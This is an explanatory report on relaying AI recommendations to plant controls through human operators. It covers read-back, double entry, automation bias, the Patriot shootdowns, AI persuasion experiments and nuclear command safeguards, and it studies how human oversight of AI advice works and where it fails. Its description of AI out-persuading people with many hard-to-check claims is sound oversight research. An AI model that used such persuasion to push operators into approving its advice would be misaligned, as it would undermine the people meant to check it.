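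### Read-back

The usual check on spoken instructions is read-back, also called three-part communication. Suppose the AI's screen is in the planning office and the control screen is in the valley. The planner telephones the operator and tells her to set the hill tank's start level to 3.2 metres. The operator repeats the instruction, including the name of the tank. The planner confirms that the operator has it right, or corrects her and starts again. The operator touches nothing until she hears the confirmation.

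The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability rules for the grid, requires operating staff who give a spoken instruction to confirm that the recipient has repeated it correctly, though not necessarily word for word. If the repetition is wrong, they must give the instruction again, and if no answer comes, they must take some other action. Nuclear plants train their control room staff in the same method and often add a phonetic alphabet, because "B" and "D" sound alike over a poor line and may identify different pumps.

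Poor communication is common enough in nuclear incidents to justify the effort. Kelly and Boring cite an analysis of 40 reports by NRC inspection teams, which found communications problems in 35 per cent of them, problems with procedures in 65 per cent, and problems with management and organisation in 83 per cent. Better telephone habits would therefore address only part of what goes wrong.

Read-back also misses some kinds of copying error. If the planner misreads 3.2 as 2.3 and says "two point three", the operator repeats "two point three" and the planner confirms it, so the setting is wrong even though both followed the procedure. If half of the utility's 0.6 daily errors arise this way, and read-back catches 90 per cent of the other half, which arise in speaking, listening or typing, 0.3 + 0.03 = 0.33 wrong settings remain each day. That is about one every three days instead of one every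 17.

Someone has to compare the two ends of the relay to catch the remaining errors. After the operator enters the figure, she reads it aloud from the controller's screen, and the planner checks it against the AI's screen, not his notes or memory. Having a different person make the comparison helps, though perhaps less than multiplying the two people's error rates would suggest. Kelly and Boring tell analysts to consider whether successive checks depend on one another. Two tired colleagues reading the same smudged display may well make the same mistake.

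### The false missile alert in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, a relay of this kind, with no AI involved, sent a false warning of a ballistic missile to telephones and broadcasters across Hawaii. In a real attack, the US military's Pacific Command would telephone the state's warning centre, and an officer there, who was supposed to use judgement, would send the warning to the public through a computer program.

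Retired brigadier general Bruce Oliveira investigated the alert for the state. According to his report, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), a supervisor started a drill at 8:06 a.m., during a shift change, by playing a recorded message over the telephone. The message began and ended with the word "exercise" said three times. According to *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), testimony to the US Senate from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), it also contained the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". One officer later said that he had heard only those words and had believed the attack was real, but everyone else in the room had heard "exercise".

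The officer opened a menu that offered a test alert and a real one, and chose the real one. He then clicked yes at the confirmation prompt. Phones began to sound at 8:07. Nobody could stop the message, because most broadcasters and the four national mobile networks passed it on automatically within seconds. McGinnis notes that neither alert system gives them discretion to question a warning.

If the officer's account is right, he meant to send a real alert, so the program's confirmation step could not have caught his error as it could have caught a slip of the mouse. Oliveira recommends a clearer prompt that names the action, but it would have failed for the same reason. He also recommends having staff repeat all directives aloud and requiring a supervisor's password to send an alert, which would probably have worked. As McGinnis points out, only one person in the room was mistaken, so a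 second officer's approval would have prevented the alert.

Correcting the error took much longer than making it. Staff cancelled the alert within six minutes, which stopped more phones from receiving it but sent no correction to people who already had. The agency's first authoritative public correction came on social media after 13 minutes, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency January 13, 2018*. A correction over the alert system took 38 minutes, because nobody had prepared one and the agency wrongly believed it had to consult federal officials first.

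The investigation describes several weaknesses that a utility would recognise. The centre had four vacant posts. It had replaced its alert software about a month earlier, and many staff considered their training inadequate. They had practised the missile checklist 26 times, but it was so brief that each shift interpreted it differently. The day supervisor had misunderstood who was running the drill and was out of the room. Colleagues said the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. The agency dismissed him, but the relay would still have been fragile with a different officer, because it depended on one person hearing one recording correctly.

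### How long a relay takes

The delay of a relay is the total time its steps take. For one pump setting, the operator might need 10 seconds to read the figure, 30 to understand it, 60 to decide, 20 to enter it and 20 to confirm it, for a total of 140 seconds. These times are illustrative, and a utility could measure its own with a stopwatch. The table compares a relay of this length with four processes.

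| Process | Time available | Can a relay of 140 seconds keep up? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid frequency response | At most 30 seconds in continental Europe | No |
| Building cooling | 5 minutes between adjustments in Google's data centres | Barely, as each adjustment takes nearly half the interval |
| Pump scheduling | Several hours for the tank on the hill | Yes, if there are few settings |
| Maintenance planning | 30 days in the agencies' fictional generator project | Yes, with time for a second opinion |

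Grid frequency response is the automatic correction that power stations and batteries make when supply and demand stop matching. The equipment must reach full response within 30 seconds and start moving well before then. A person relaying one figure would be too slow even with no decision to make, because reading, entering and confirming it would take 50 seconds. People can contribute earlier, for example by deciding in the morning how much reserve to keep ready. CISA and ASD's ACSC report that makers of industrial equipment increasingly build in models that predict grid frequency, which could inform such a decision.

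In pump scheduling, the difficulty is that settings queue up while the operator works through them. When the AI issues 50 settings at once for the 25 tanks, an operator working alone at 140 seconds each needs 50 × 140 = 7,000 seconds. The last tank receives its setting almost two hours late, and by then the forecast it was based on may have changed. The operator could start with the tanks nearest to their limits, but would have to work out which they are.

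### Data-centre cooling at Google

Google's data centres are a well-documented case of an operator removing the human relay. The pumps, chillers and cooling towers that cool them affect one another in ways that fixed rules describe poorly. In 2016, two years before the AI took direct control, Google and DeepMind developed a system that only recommended settings. It used neural networks trained on past sensor readings. Some predicted how efficiently the building would use energy, and others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could discard recommendations that would take the plant outside its limits. In tests on a working data centre, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent.

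At that stage, data-centre managers decided whether to carry out each recommendation instead of simply copying it across, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). They also learned from the recommendations, for instance that spreading the load over more machines could save energy. But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work.

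The direct control that followed ran in five-minute rounds, or 288 a day. At 140 seconds a round, a person relaying the settings would have had to work more than 11 hours a day for each plant, even if each round changed only one setting. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google operator, gives another reason for automating in MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers cool*. He says automation let the company make finer adjustments more often and with fewer mistakes.

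The published case for removing the human relay is mainly that it saves labour, and the energy figures don't show that direct control saved more energy. Gamble and Gao report that the saving was 12 per cent at launch and took nine months to reach 30 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the tests of the advisory system. The two results come from different periods, and the AI in direct control had a narrower range to work in, so comparing them directly would be misleading.

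Google replaced the managers' judgement with engineered safeguards. Besides the limits and the local check that applied to every action, the AI estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence. If the system broke a safety constraint, the plant switched automatically to a neutral state, and a gradual transfer prevented sudden changes. Another of the eight safeguards was constant communication between the plant and the AI, which ran in the cloud. This is reasonable for a system that adjusts equipment every five minutes, but it is the opposite of separation because it requires a permanent electronic path from outside the plant to the controls.

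By 2025, this kind of control was a commercial product. Jim Gao, one of the system's developers, had co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI to run cooling plants. Yokogawa's AI at the ENEOS Materials chemical plant also works without a person relaying its outputs. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC gives an example of the other arrangement, in which a predictive maintenance system can only read plant data and engineers monitor its recommendations for outliers. Both fit the table of time limits, since maintenance planning can wait for a person, but it is expensive to have a person relay changes to a cooling plant's settings every few minutes.

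### Staff, lost detail and shortcuts

At 140 seconds each, carrying 200 settings a day through all five steps takes nearly eight hours. One person with no other duties could do it in a shift, but the settings arrive day and night. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and illness, which is more than the entire technical staff of many small utilities. Adding a second person for read-back requires even more staff.

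If the operator skips understanding and deciding, each setting takes 50 seconds and the day's work falls to less than three hours. This saves her five hours, and on most days the pumps run the same way because the AI is usually right. If a utility assigns her other work without reducing the number of settings, she will in practice copy the settings without evaluating them, even if its procedures require a review.

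Fatigue also makes people less reliable at relaying information. Kelly and Boring remind their trainees that human reliability varies over the day, and a human relay has to work even at four in the morning. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms from an AI add to operators' mental load and can lead to further errors. If the AI marks 20 settings a day as urgent and 19 turn out to be routine, the operator will probably check the twentieth less carefully.

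Some information gets lost even when every figure arrives correctly. Suppose the AI recommends a stop level of 4.8 metres, with a note that its confidence is low because the weather feed failed overnight. The control screen has a box for the level but nowhere to enter the note, so the next shift sees 4.8 and has no reason to question it. The AI system may also receive no record of what happened. If the operator rejected its advice and nobody recorded why, engineers can't use her objection to improve the model.

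People relaying information lose more of it when they have to summarise. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, the plan for a medical research trial, cites an error rate of about 30 per cent when one person extracts information from scientific articles, counting even small discrepancies as errors. Experience did not affect the rate. Extraction involves finding and interpreting the relevant passage, so the figure is a poor guide to how often people miscopy a number from a screen. It is more relevant when an operator condenses three paragraphs of a language model's advice into one sentence over the telephone.

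People under pressure also take shortcuts. A technician might photograph the AI's screen and type from the photograph later, after the AI has issued new figures. He might carry a spreadsheet across on a USB drive, or write a small program that copies the settings from one computer to the other. The photograph only makes the figures out of date, but the drive and the program give the AI an electronic path to the controls that does not appear on the utility's map of connections. The technician may think of both as just faster typing. Managers are more likely to prevent these shortcuts by reducing the number of settings technicians have to enter than by forbidding the shortcuts.

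### Remedies, and the ones that reopen the path

The cheapest remedy is a structured form, in which the AI's screen and the control screen list the same tanks in the same order and units, so the operator doesn't have to search or convert. The form reduces omissions and mix-ups between tanks, but it cannot detect a wrong digit. A range check on the control screen, like the limits in a filtering gateway, stops only implausible values.

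Double entry catches many of the plausible errors. Two people type each setting separately, and the control screen accepts it only if the entries match. If each person gets 0.3 per cent of settings wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same setting 9 times in a million (0.003 × 0.003). At 200 settings a day, that is about once in 18 months. Even then, the two wrong figures will usually differ, and the screen will reject them. *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012) describes double entry as laborious but the definitive gold standard for getting paper forms into a computer.

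Results in practice are mixed. The West African project reported no remaining errors after supervisors had resolved every disagreement, but comparing entries cannot reveal a value that both typists got wrong in the same way. *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* compared double entry with an automatic program on the records of 100 lung tests. Double entry still left six errors in 1,100 values, five of them typing errors, while the program's results were fully reproducible. That error rate of 0.5 per cent is worse than the 0.3 per cent assumed above for a single typist, which is a reason to doubt the calculation that treats errors as independent.

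A check character gives much of the benefit without a second typist. Banks and publishers use the method for account and book numbers. The AI multiplies the six digits of the two settings by 1 to 6 in order, adds the results and divides the sum by 11. The remainder is the check character, with X standing for 10. For levels of 3.20 and 4.80 metres, the sum is 3×1 + 2×2 + 0×3 + 4×4 + 8×5 + 0×6 = 63, which leaves a remainder of 8. The operator types the six digits and the 8, and the control screen repeats the calculation. If she types 2.30 instead of 3.20, the sum is 64 and the remainder is 9, so the screen rejects the entry. With six digits, the method catches every single wrong digit and every swap of two different digits, but it does not check whether the AI's advice was good.

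The remaining remedies avoid typing. With a signed file, the AI server attaches a digital signature, a code that the control system can use to verify where the file came from and that nobody has altered it since. An operator then carries the file across on a USB drive. This removes nearly all copying errors but reduces the operator to a courier. The signature also doesn't show that the file was safe when it was signed, because an intruder who controls the AI server can sign a malicious file too.

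| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses | Electronic path from the AI to the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured form | Omissions, wrong tank or unit | Wrong digits | None |
| Range check | Absurd values | Plausible wrong values | None |
| Double entry | Errors by one typist | Errors both typists make | None |
| Check character | Any single wrong digit, any two swapped digits | Bad advice, figures for the wrong tank | None |
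| Signed file on a USB drive | Copying errors, tampering after signing | Bad advice, tampering before signing | Reopened each time someone plugs in the drive |
| Code scanned from the AI's screen | Copying errors | Bad advice | Reopened, in one direction |
| "Approve" button that sends the setting | Copying errors | Bad advice that the operator approves | Reopened permanently |

The approve button is a form of logical separation, because only software makes the AI's command wait for the operator's click, and an administrator who finds the clicking tedious could switch that requirement off. It looks most like a human relay because the operator still sees each setting and can refuse it. The button may be a sensible choice for a cooling plant with an adjustment every five minutes, provided that the owner protects the link as a control channel and does not count it as hardware separation.

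For the utility with 25 tanks, range checks and check characters probably offer the most benefit for the effort, since they add almost no labour and require no connection. If two technicians still can't keep up, the utility could ask the AI for one pair of levels per tank per day instead of four. That would leave 50 settings and about two hours of work a day, but the electricity bill would be somewhat higher.

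## Whether people catch wrong advice

A human relay stops code from crossing between the AI and the pumps but doesn't by itself block bad advice, so protection against bad advice depends on the operator's judgement.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the 200 daily recommendations for the 25 tanks are wrong, and that the operator catches half of those. Two recommendations are then wrong each day, and one reaches the pumps. With the copying rates assumed earlier, read-back left about one copying error every three days, and a full comparison of the two screens left one every 17 days. Wrong advice would therefore cause about three times as many wrong settings as copying with read-back, and about 17 times as many as copying with the full comparison. All of these rates are illustrative, and the table shows results for other assumptions.

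| Wrong recommendations | Share the operator catches | Wrong settings that reach the pumps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (2 a day) | None | 2 a day |
| 1% (2 a day) | 50% | 1 a day |
| 1% (2 a day) | 97% | One in about 17 days |
| 0.1% (1 in 5 days) | 10% | One in 5 or 6 days |

The last row assumes that a better AI makes the operator less watchful. The utility still benefits from the better AI because fewer wrong settings get through than in the second row, but the operator's review contributes very little.

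She can also reject good recommendations. If she refuses 5 per cent of the 198 good ones she receives each day, that is about ten a day. Here the utility only wastes some electricity, but in other settings people can die when good advice is refused.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the operator enters a start level that is too low. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when the AI has not flagged a failing pump. Psychologists distinguish this bias from complacency, a lapse in monitoring. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, attributes both to how people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a paper on advice from language models.

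The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin recount in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026).

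Automation bias can get worse when a system has a good record, because an operator who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row has little reason to study the next one closely. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

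### Experiments with aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they made ten identifications, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct.

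People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent in the middle and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by a technology but not enough to see its limits. These figures measure willingness to switch, though, and include switches towards correct advice. The survey also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

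In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the original sample who had attended university. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all these rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI.

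This result is encouraging for armed forces, but its cause is uncertain. The cadets' training may explain the difference, as the researchers suggest. However, the two surveys took place three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Background in AI did not predict errors in this smaller comparison. The cadets were also students answering a survey alone, without pressure from an enemy or a commander.

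Both groups failed to switch to correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates distrust, because it seems to include people who were right from the start and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues describe the measure as covering advice that contradicted the person's first answer, but the public sample contains 1,592 rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45 per cent = 1,580).

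The water utility can't use the results for wrong advice directly in its calculation either. The experiment did not count a participant as biased if she had already made the same mistake as the AI, because she had no need to switch her answer. At the utility, the bad setting would still reach the pumps.

### Doctors and language models

*AI Consilium* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for AI second opinions, summarises several trials in which doctors used language models. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly on its own. In a later trial of treatment decisions, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. Everett and colleagues reported in 2026 that doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but their trial did not show that doctors and AI together outperformed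 the AI alone.

If a reviewer caught the AI's mistakes and left its correct answers alone, the two together would outperform the AI alone. The trials suggest that doctors miss some mistakes, reject some correct answers, or both. Because the trials used written cases, they are better evidence of doctors' judgement than of how staff would use the tool on a busy ward.

Explanations don't necessarily help people catch wrong advice. *AI Consilium* cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though they contained significant errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging an AI they know to be right most of the time, and likewise concludes that it is difficult to give such judges useful help.

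### When the AI can argue

Unlike a forecasting model that displays two numbers, a language model can argue for its output. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, preprint, June 2026, since revised). In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, exchanged messages with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

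The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a neutral conversation, they moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the share donated by 21.3 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for professional fundraisers.

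AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only matched debaters whom they had coached in the meantime, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other party had made things up.

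A control room differs from this study in ways that should help the operator. She has training, instruments and responsibility for the result. By the next morning she can also see whether the tank ran low, whereas a measurement can't settle a question of policy. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade, and the utility would not do that. A £1 donation is closer to an action than an opinion is, but the donor risks almost nothing.

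Like the participants, the operator reads fluent text from a source she can't question in person, and has no time to check every statement. Expertise may not protect her much. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but that doesn't help an operator who acts within minutes.

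The study therefore shows that a language model can be very persuasive without being accurate, but we can't infer from it how often an operator would be persuaded. It does support the simple precaution of limiting the AI to a fixed form with two levels and one line of reasons. A 300-word argument for a start level would give the operator more reasons to believe it without giving her more time to check it.

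### The Patriot crews

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar to find and classify aircraft and missiles, then fires missiles at those it labels hostile. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. Its software in 2003 was conventional automation, not modern AI. During the invasion of Iraq that year, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, although people had the formal power to prevent both launches.

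The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The aircraft's identification equipment, which should have answered an electronic challenge, had probably lost power. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired, killing both airmen.

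US Central Command found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures, as DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Ministry of Defence judged that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

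The crew also had almost nothing to check the classification against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Nobody had loaded a set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The British inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with faulty equipment.

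Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that commanders then put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, so that someone could take a second look before it fired. In early April, electromagnetic interference created a false missile track. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile, locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

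John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, warned in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode. He writes that officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the console satisfied the requirement for human control. In his view, a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

The system's overall record shows why the crews trusted it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reports that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, and none caused damage. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot mistakenly shot down aircraft on two of these sorties, a tiny fraction of the total but 18 per cent of its eleven engagements. The crew sees only the alarms, and when real threats are that rare, a substantial share of those alarms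 will be false even if the classifier is very accurate.

Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft over Iraq was American or British. A Patriot crew could have used that knowledge only if it first doubted that the object was a missile, and its training had discouraged that.

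Afterwards, the Army's researchers recommended more effective operator control and more expert crews, according to the Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. The Army began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley found in 2017 that training was hardly any longer, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

### Something to check against

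The water utility could put its operator in much the same position as the crew that shot down the Tornado. Suppose the flow meter again reads 20 per cent low. Everything on the AI's screen supports a start level of 2.5 metres, because it all comes from that faulty meter. If the display looks the same whether the advice is right or wrong, she won't be able to tell which by studying it for longer.

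Review is therefore useful only if the reviewer has independent information. At the utility, it could come from the pumps' running hours, a mechanical gauge on the tank or a telephone call to the dairy that uses the most water. None of these should pass through the AI or depend on its sensors.

A second source also helps the operator decide which recommendations to check. Suppose a simple estimate from pump hours disagrees with 90 per cent of the AI's wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of its good ones. If the AI makes 200 recommendations a day and two are wrong, the estimate flags an average of 1.8 wrong ones and 9.9 good ones. The operator then has about 12 recommendations to investigate instead of 200, and roughly one in seven of those is wrong, compared with one in a hundred overall. If she resolves every flagged case correctly, one wrong setting gets through every five days on average.

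Most flags will still be false alarms, which will gradually make her less attentive. The utility could raise the threshold for a flag, but it would then miss more of the wrong settings.

### Forming a view first

Another remedy is to have the operator write down her own figure before she sees the AI's. A large difference then prompts her to find out why, and she can't persuade herself afterwards that she would have chosen 2.5 metres anyway.

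The evidence for this is modest. Participants in the aircraft experiments always answered first, and some still changed their answers to match wrong advice. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, as *AI Consilium* summarises it, doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or second opinion. Making 200 estimates at one minute each would also add more than three hours a day, so the utility might ask for her own figure only on ten random settings and on any large change.

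### Stated uncertainty

An AI can also mark the recommendations it is unsure of. If the marks are accurate, the operator can use them to decide where to spend her time. Labels influence some people. The West Point cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. The description made little difference to members of the public.

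Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But they had randomised the accuracy of the advice, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. The cadets responded sensibly to what the researchers told them, but an operator who relied on an AI's stated confidence in the same way would be misled when that confidence was wrong. The utility can test for this by counting how many of the recommendations that the AI rated 90 per cent certain turned out well. If only seven in ten did, the operator should ignore the ratings until engineers have corrected them. Even ratings that pass this test may fail when a meter breaks, because the AI does not detect that its data is false.

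### Planted errors

A utility can measure how often its operators catch wrong advice by occasionally adding a wrong recommendation. Airport security services similarly add images of weapons to X-ray pictures of harmless bags.

The planted settings must not reach the pumps. The utility can give them a wrong check character, so that the control screen rejects them if the operator types them in. If the utility plants one a day for 100 days and she catches 50, her true catch rate is probably between 40 and 60 per cent. Waiting for real errors would take longer, and the utility might never learn about the ones she missed.

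The tests may also keep her alert, since errors become less rare. They can mislead managers, though, if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. She only has to be paying attention to notice a start level of nine metres in a six-metre tank, but she has to check other sources to catch a plausible level based on a faulty meter. Patriot training before 2003 had a similar gap, because it concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms.

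### Time to refuse

All these methods need time, and the operator must be able to refuse the advice without causing harm. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide, and if the object had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them. At the hill tank, the operator can keep yesterday's levels for several hours while she investigates, and the worst likely result is a higher electricity bill.

The owner can often create this time. A utility could require the AI to issue its recommendations two hours before they take effect, and keep the old setting unless the operator approves a new one. The utility should also avoid rewarding approvals over refusals. If managers question her about every refusal but never about an approval, she will soon learn to approve.

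### What a reviewer still adds

A human reviewer may be worth paying for even if doctors with AI do no better than AI alone, because average accuracy on test cases doesn't account for information that people have and the model lacks. The operator may have heard that a water main has burst or that the fire brigade is fighting a warehouse fire, neither of which is in the AI's data. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that people keep an advantage in interpreting context and making moral judgements, but they did not test this in an experiment. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* calls human operators essential for preventing mistaken shootdowns, while acknowledging that the right balance between person and machine is hard to achieve. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false report of American missiles partly because he sensed that the warning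 did not fit the situation.

The other reason is accountability. A named person can explain a decision, and an organisation that must name someone has an incentive to check whether the decision was sound. In war, the law may also require human judgement. But naming a person can hide the real cause of a failure. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not stopped the engagement. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers personally responsible, according to a *Washington Post* report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

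The same question would arise if the water utility's operator approved a bad setting and a tank ran dry. The utility could fairly hold her responsible if she had a second gauge, an hour to look at it and permission to refuse. But the managers who designed her job would be mainly responsible if she had only the AI's own graph and 199 other settings to enter.

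## Nuclear command and control

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to nuclear forces. People relay information at almost every stage, and they did so long before anyone proposed adding modern AI. The designers of the US system try to satisfy what Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, calls the "always/never rule". The weapons must always work when the President orders their use, and never otherwise. A water utility can let its pumps stop at the first sign of trouble, but a nuclear force that shut down at every doubt would fail the "always" requirement.

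### From the sensor to the crew

The table follows a US order from the first warning to the weapon. Other nuclear-armed states reveal less about this process, but Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, knows of none in which a leader can press a button that sends a signal directly to the missiles. In every known case, people pass the decision down a chain of command.

| Stage | What the equipment does | What people relay or check |
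|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites detect the heat of rocket motors, and radars later track the missiles | Operators confirm that the sensors are working |
| Assessment | Computers combine the reports and predict where the missiles will land | Officers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, judge whether the threat is real and inform other command posts |
| Conference | Secure lines connect the command posts | Officers describe the attack to more senior people and finally to the President |
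| Decision | A secure line connects the President to the military | The President chooses an option and proves his identity with codes from a card |
| Order | Radio and satellite links carry a short encrypted message | Staff at the Pentagon's command centre compose and authenticate the message |
| Execution | Coded locks and launch equipment wait for the right inputs | Crew members compare the message with sealed codes, and two of them must act together |

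People in the chain judge the information they pass on until the President decides, but afterwards they check only that the order is genuine. A missile crew compares the codes in the message with those in a sealed packet, but is not asked whether the attack that prompted the order was real. These later checks therefore protect against a forged order, but not against a genuine order based on a false warning. An AI with no connection to any missile could still contribute to a disaster by misleading the people at the top of the chain.

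### Separation inside the weapon

The strictest separation is in the weapon itself. In 1961 a US bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming steps as it fell, and an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of US weapons, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion. Sandia's engineers went on to develop a safety design based on three principles.

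The first is isolation, which here means a barrier around the parts that set off the explosives. The barrier keeps out electrical energy from lightning, a crushed battery or a short circuit. Energy can enter only through a switch called a strong link.

The second principle is that the strong link opens only for a signal that is very unlikely to arise by accident. It requires a long pattern of two kinds of pulse in the right order, rather than an ordinary voltage, which a loose wire in a burning aircraft could supply. With 24 pulses there are 2^24 possible patterns, so a random one has about one chance in 16.8 million of being right. If the switch locks after a wrong attempt, only one pattern can be tried.

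The third principle is that the weapon should fail safe. A severe enough fire would destroy the barrier and the strong link, so engineers add a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to explode and that fails at a lower temperature, making the weapon a dud before its protection fails. Since 1968, the US has required the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to be below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a crash or fire.

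Coded locks, known as permissive action links, guard against deliberate misuse. Most US nuclear weapons have them, and a crew without the code can't arm the weapon. Two-person control adds a human barrier by requiring two authorised people to each confirm and carry out a critical step. Under a related arrangement called split knowledge, no single person has enough information to complete the procedure.

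These devices would obstruct an AI as well as a person, as long as nobody gave it the codes or connected it to the equipment that generates the pulses. Hays discusses using AI at this stage to strengthen authentication and detect anomalies. He also warns that an intruder could corrupt or deceive the software, and that the locks are designed to slow the process down, whereas engineers usually tune AI for speed.

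### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Most of the public evidence about how people catch false warnings comes from a few incidents at NORAD's underground command post in Colorado. US Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated them for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explains that the system checked each warning against two different physical effects. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a launch, and radars then detected the missile itself. A forest fire might set off a heat sensor, but it would not produce a radar track.

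On 9 November 1979, warning displays showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked with the warning sensors, which had detected no launch. Somebody had accidentally put simulated data into the live warning computers. Lin repeats the common explanation that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion and attributes the alarm to attack-simulation software. According to the Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

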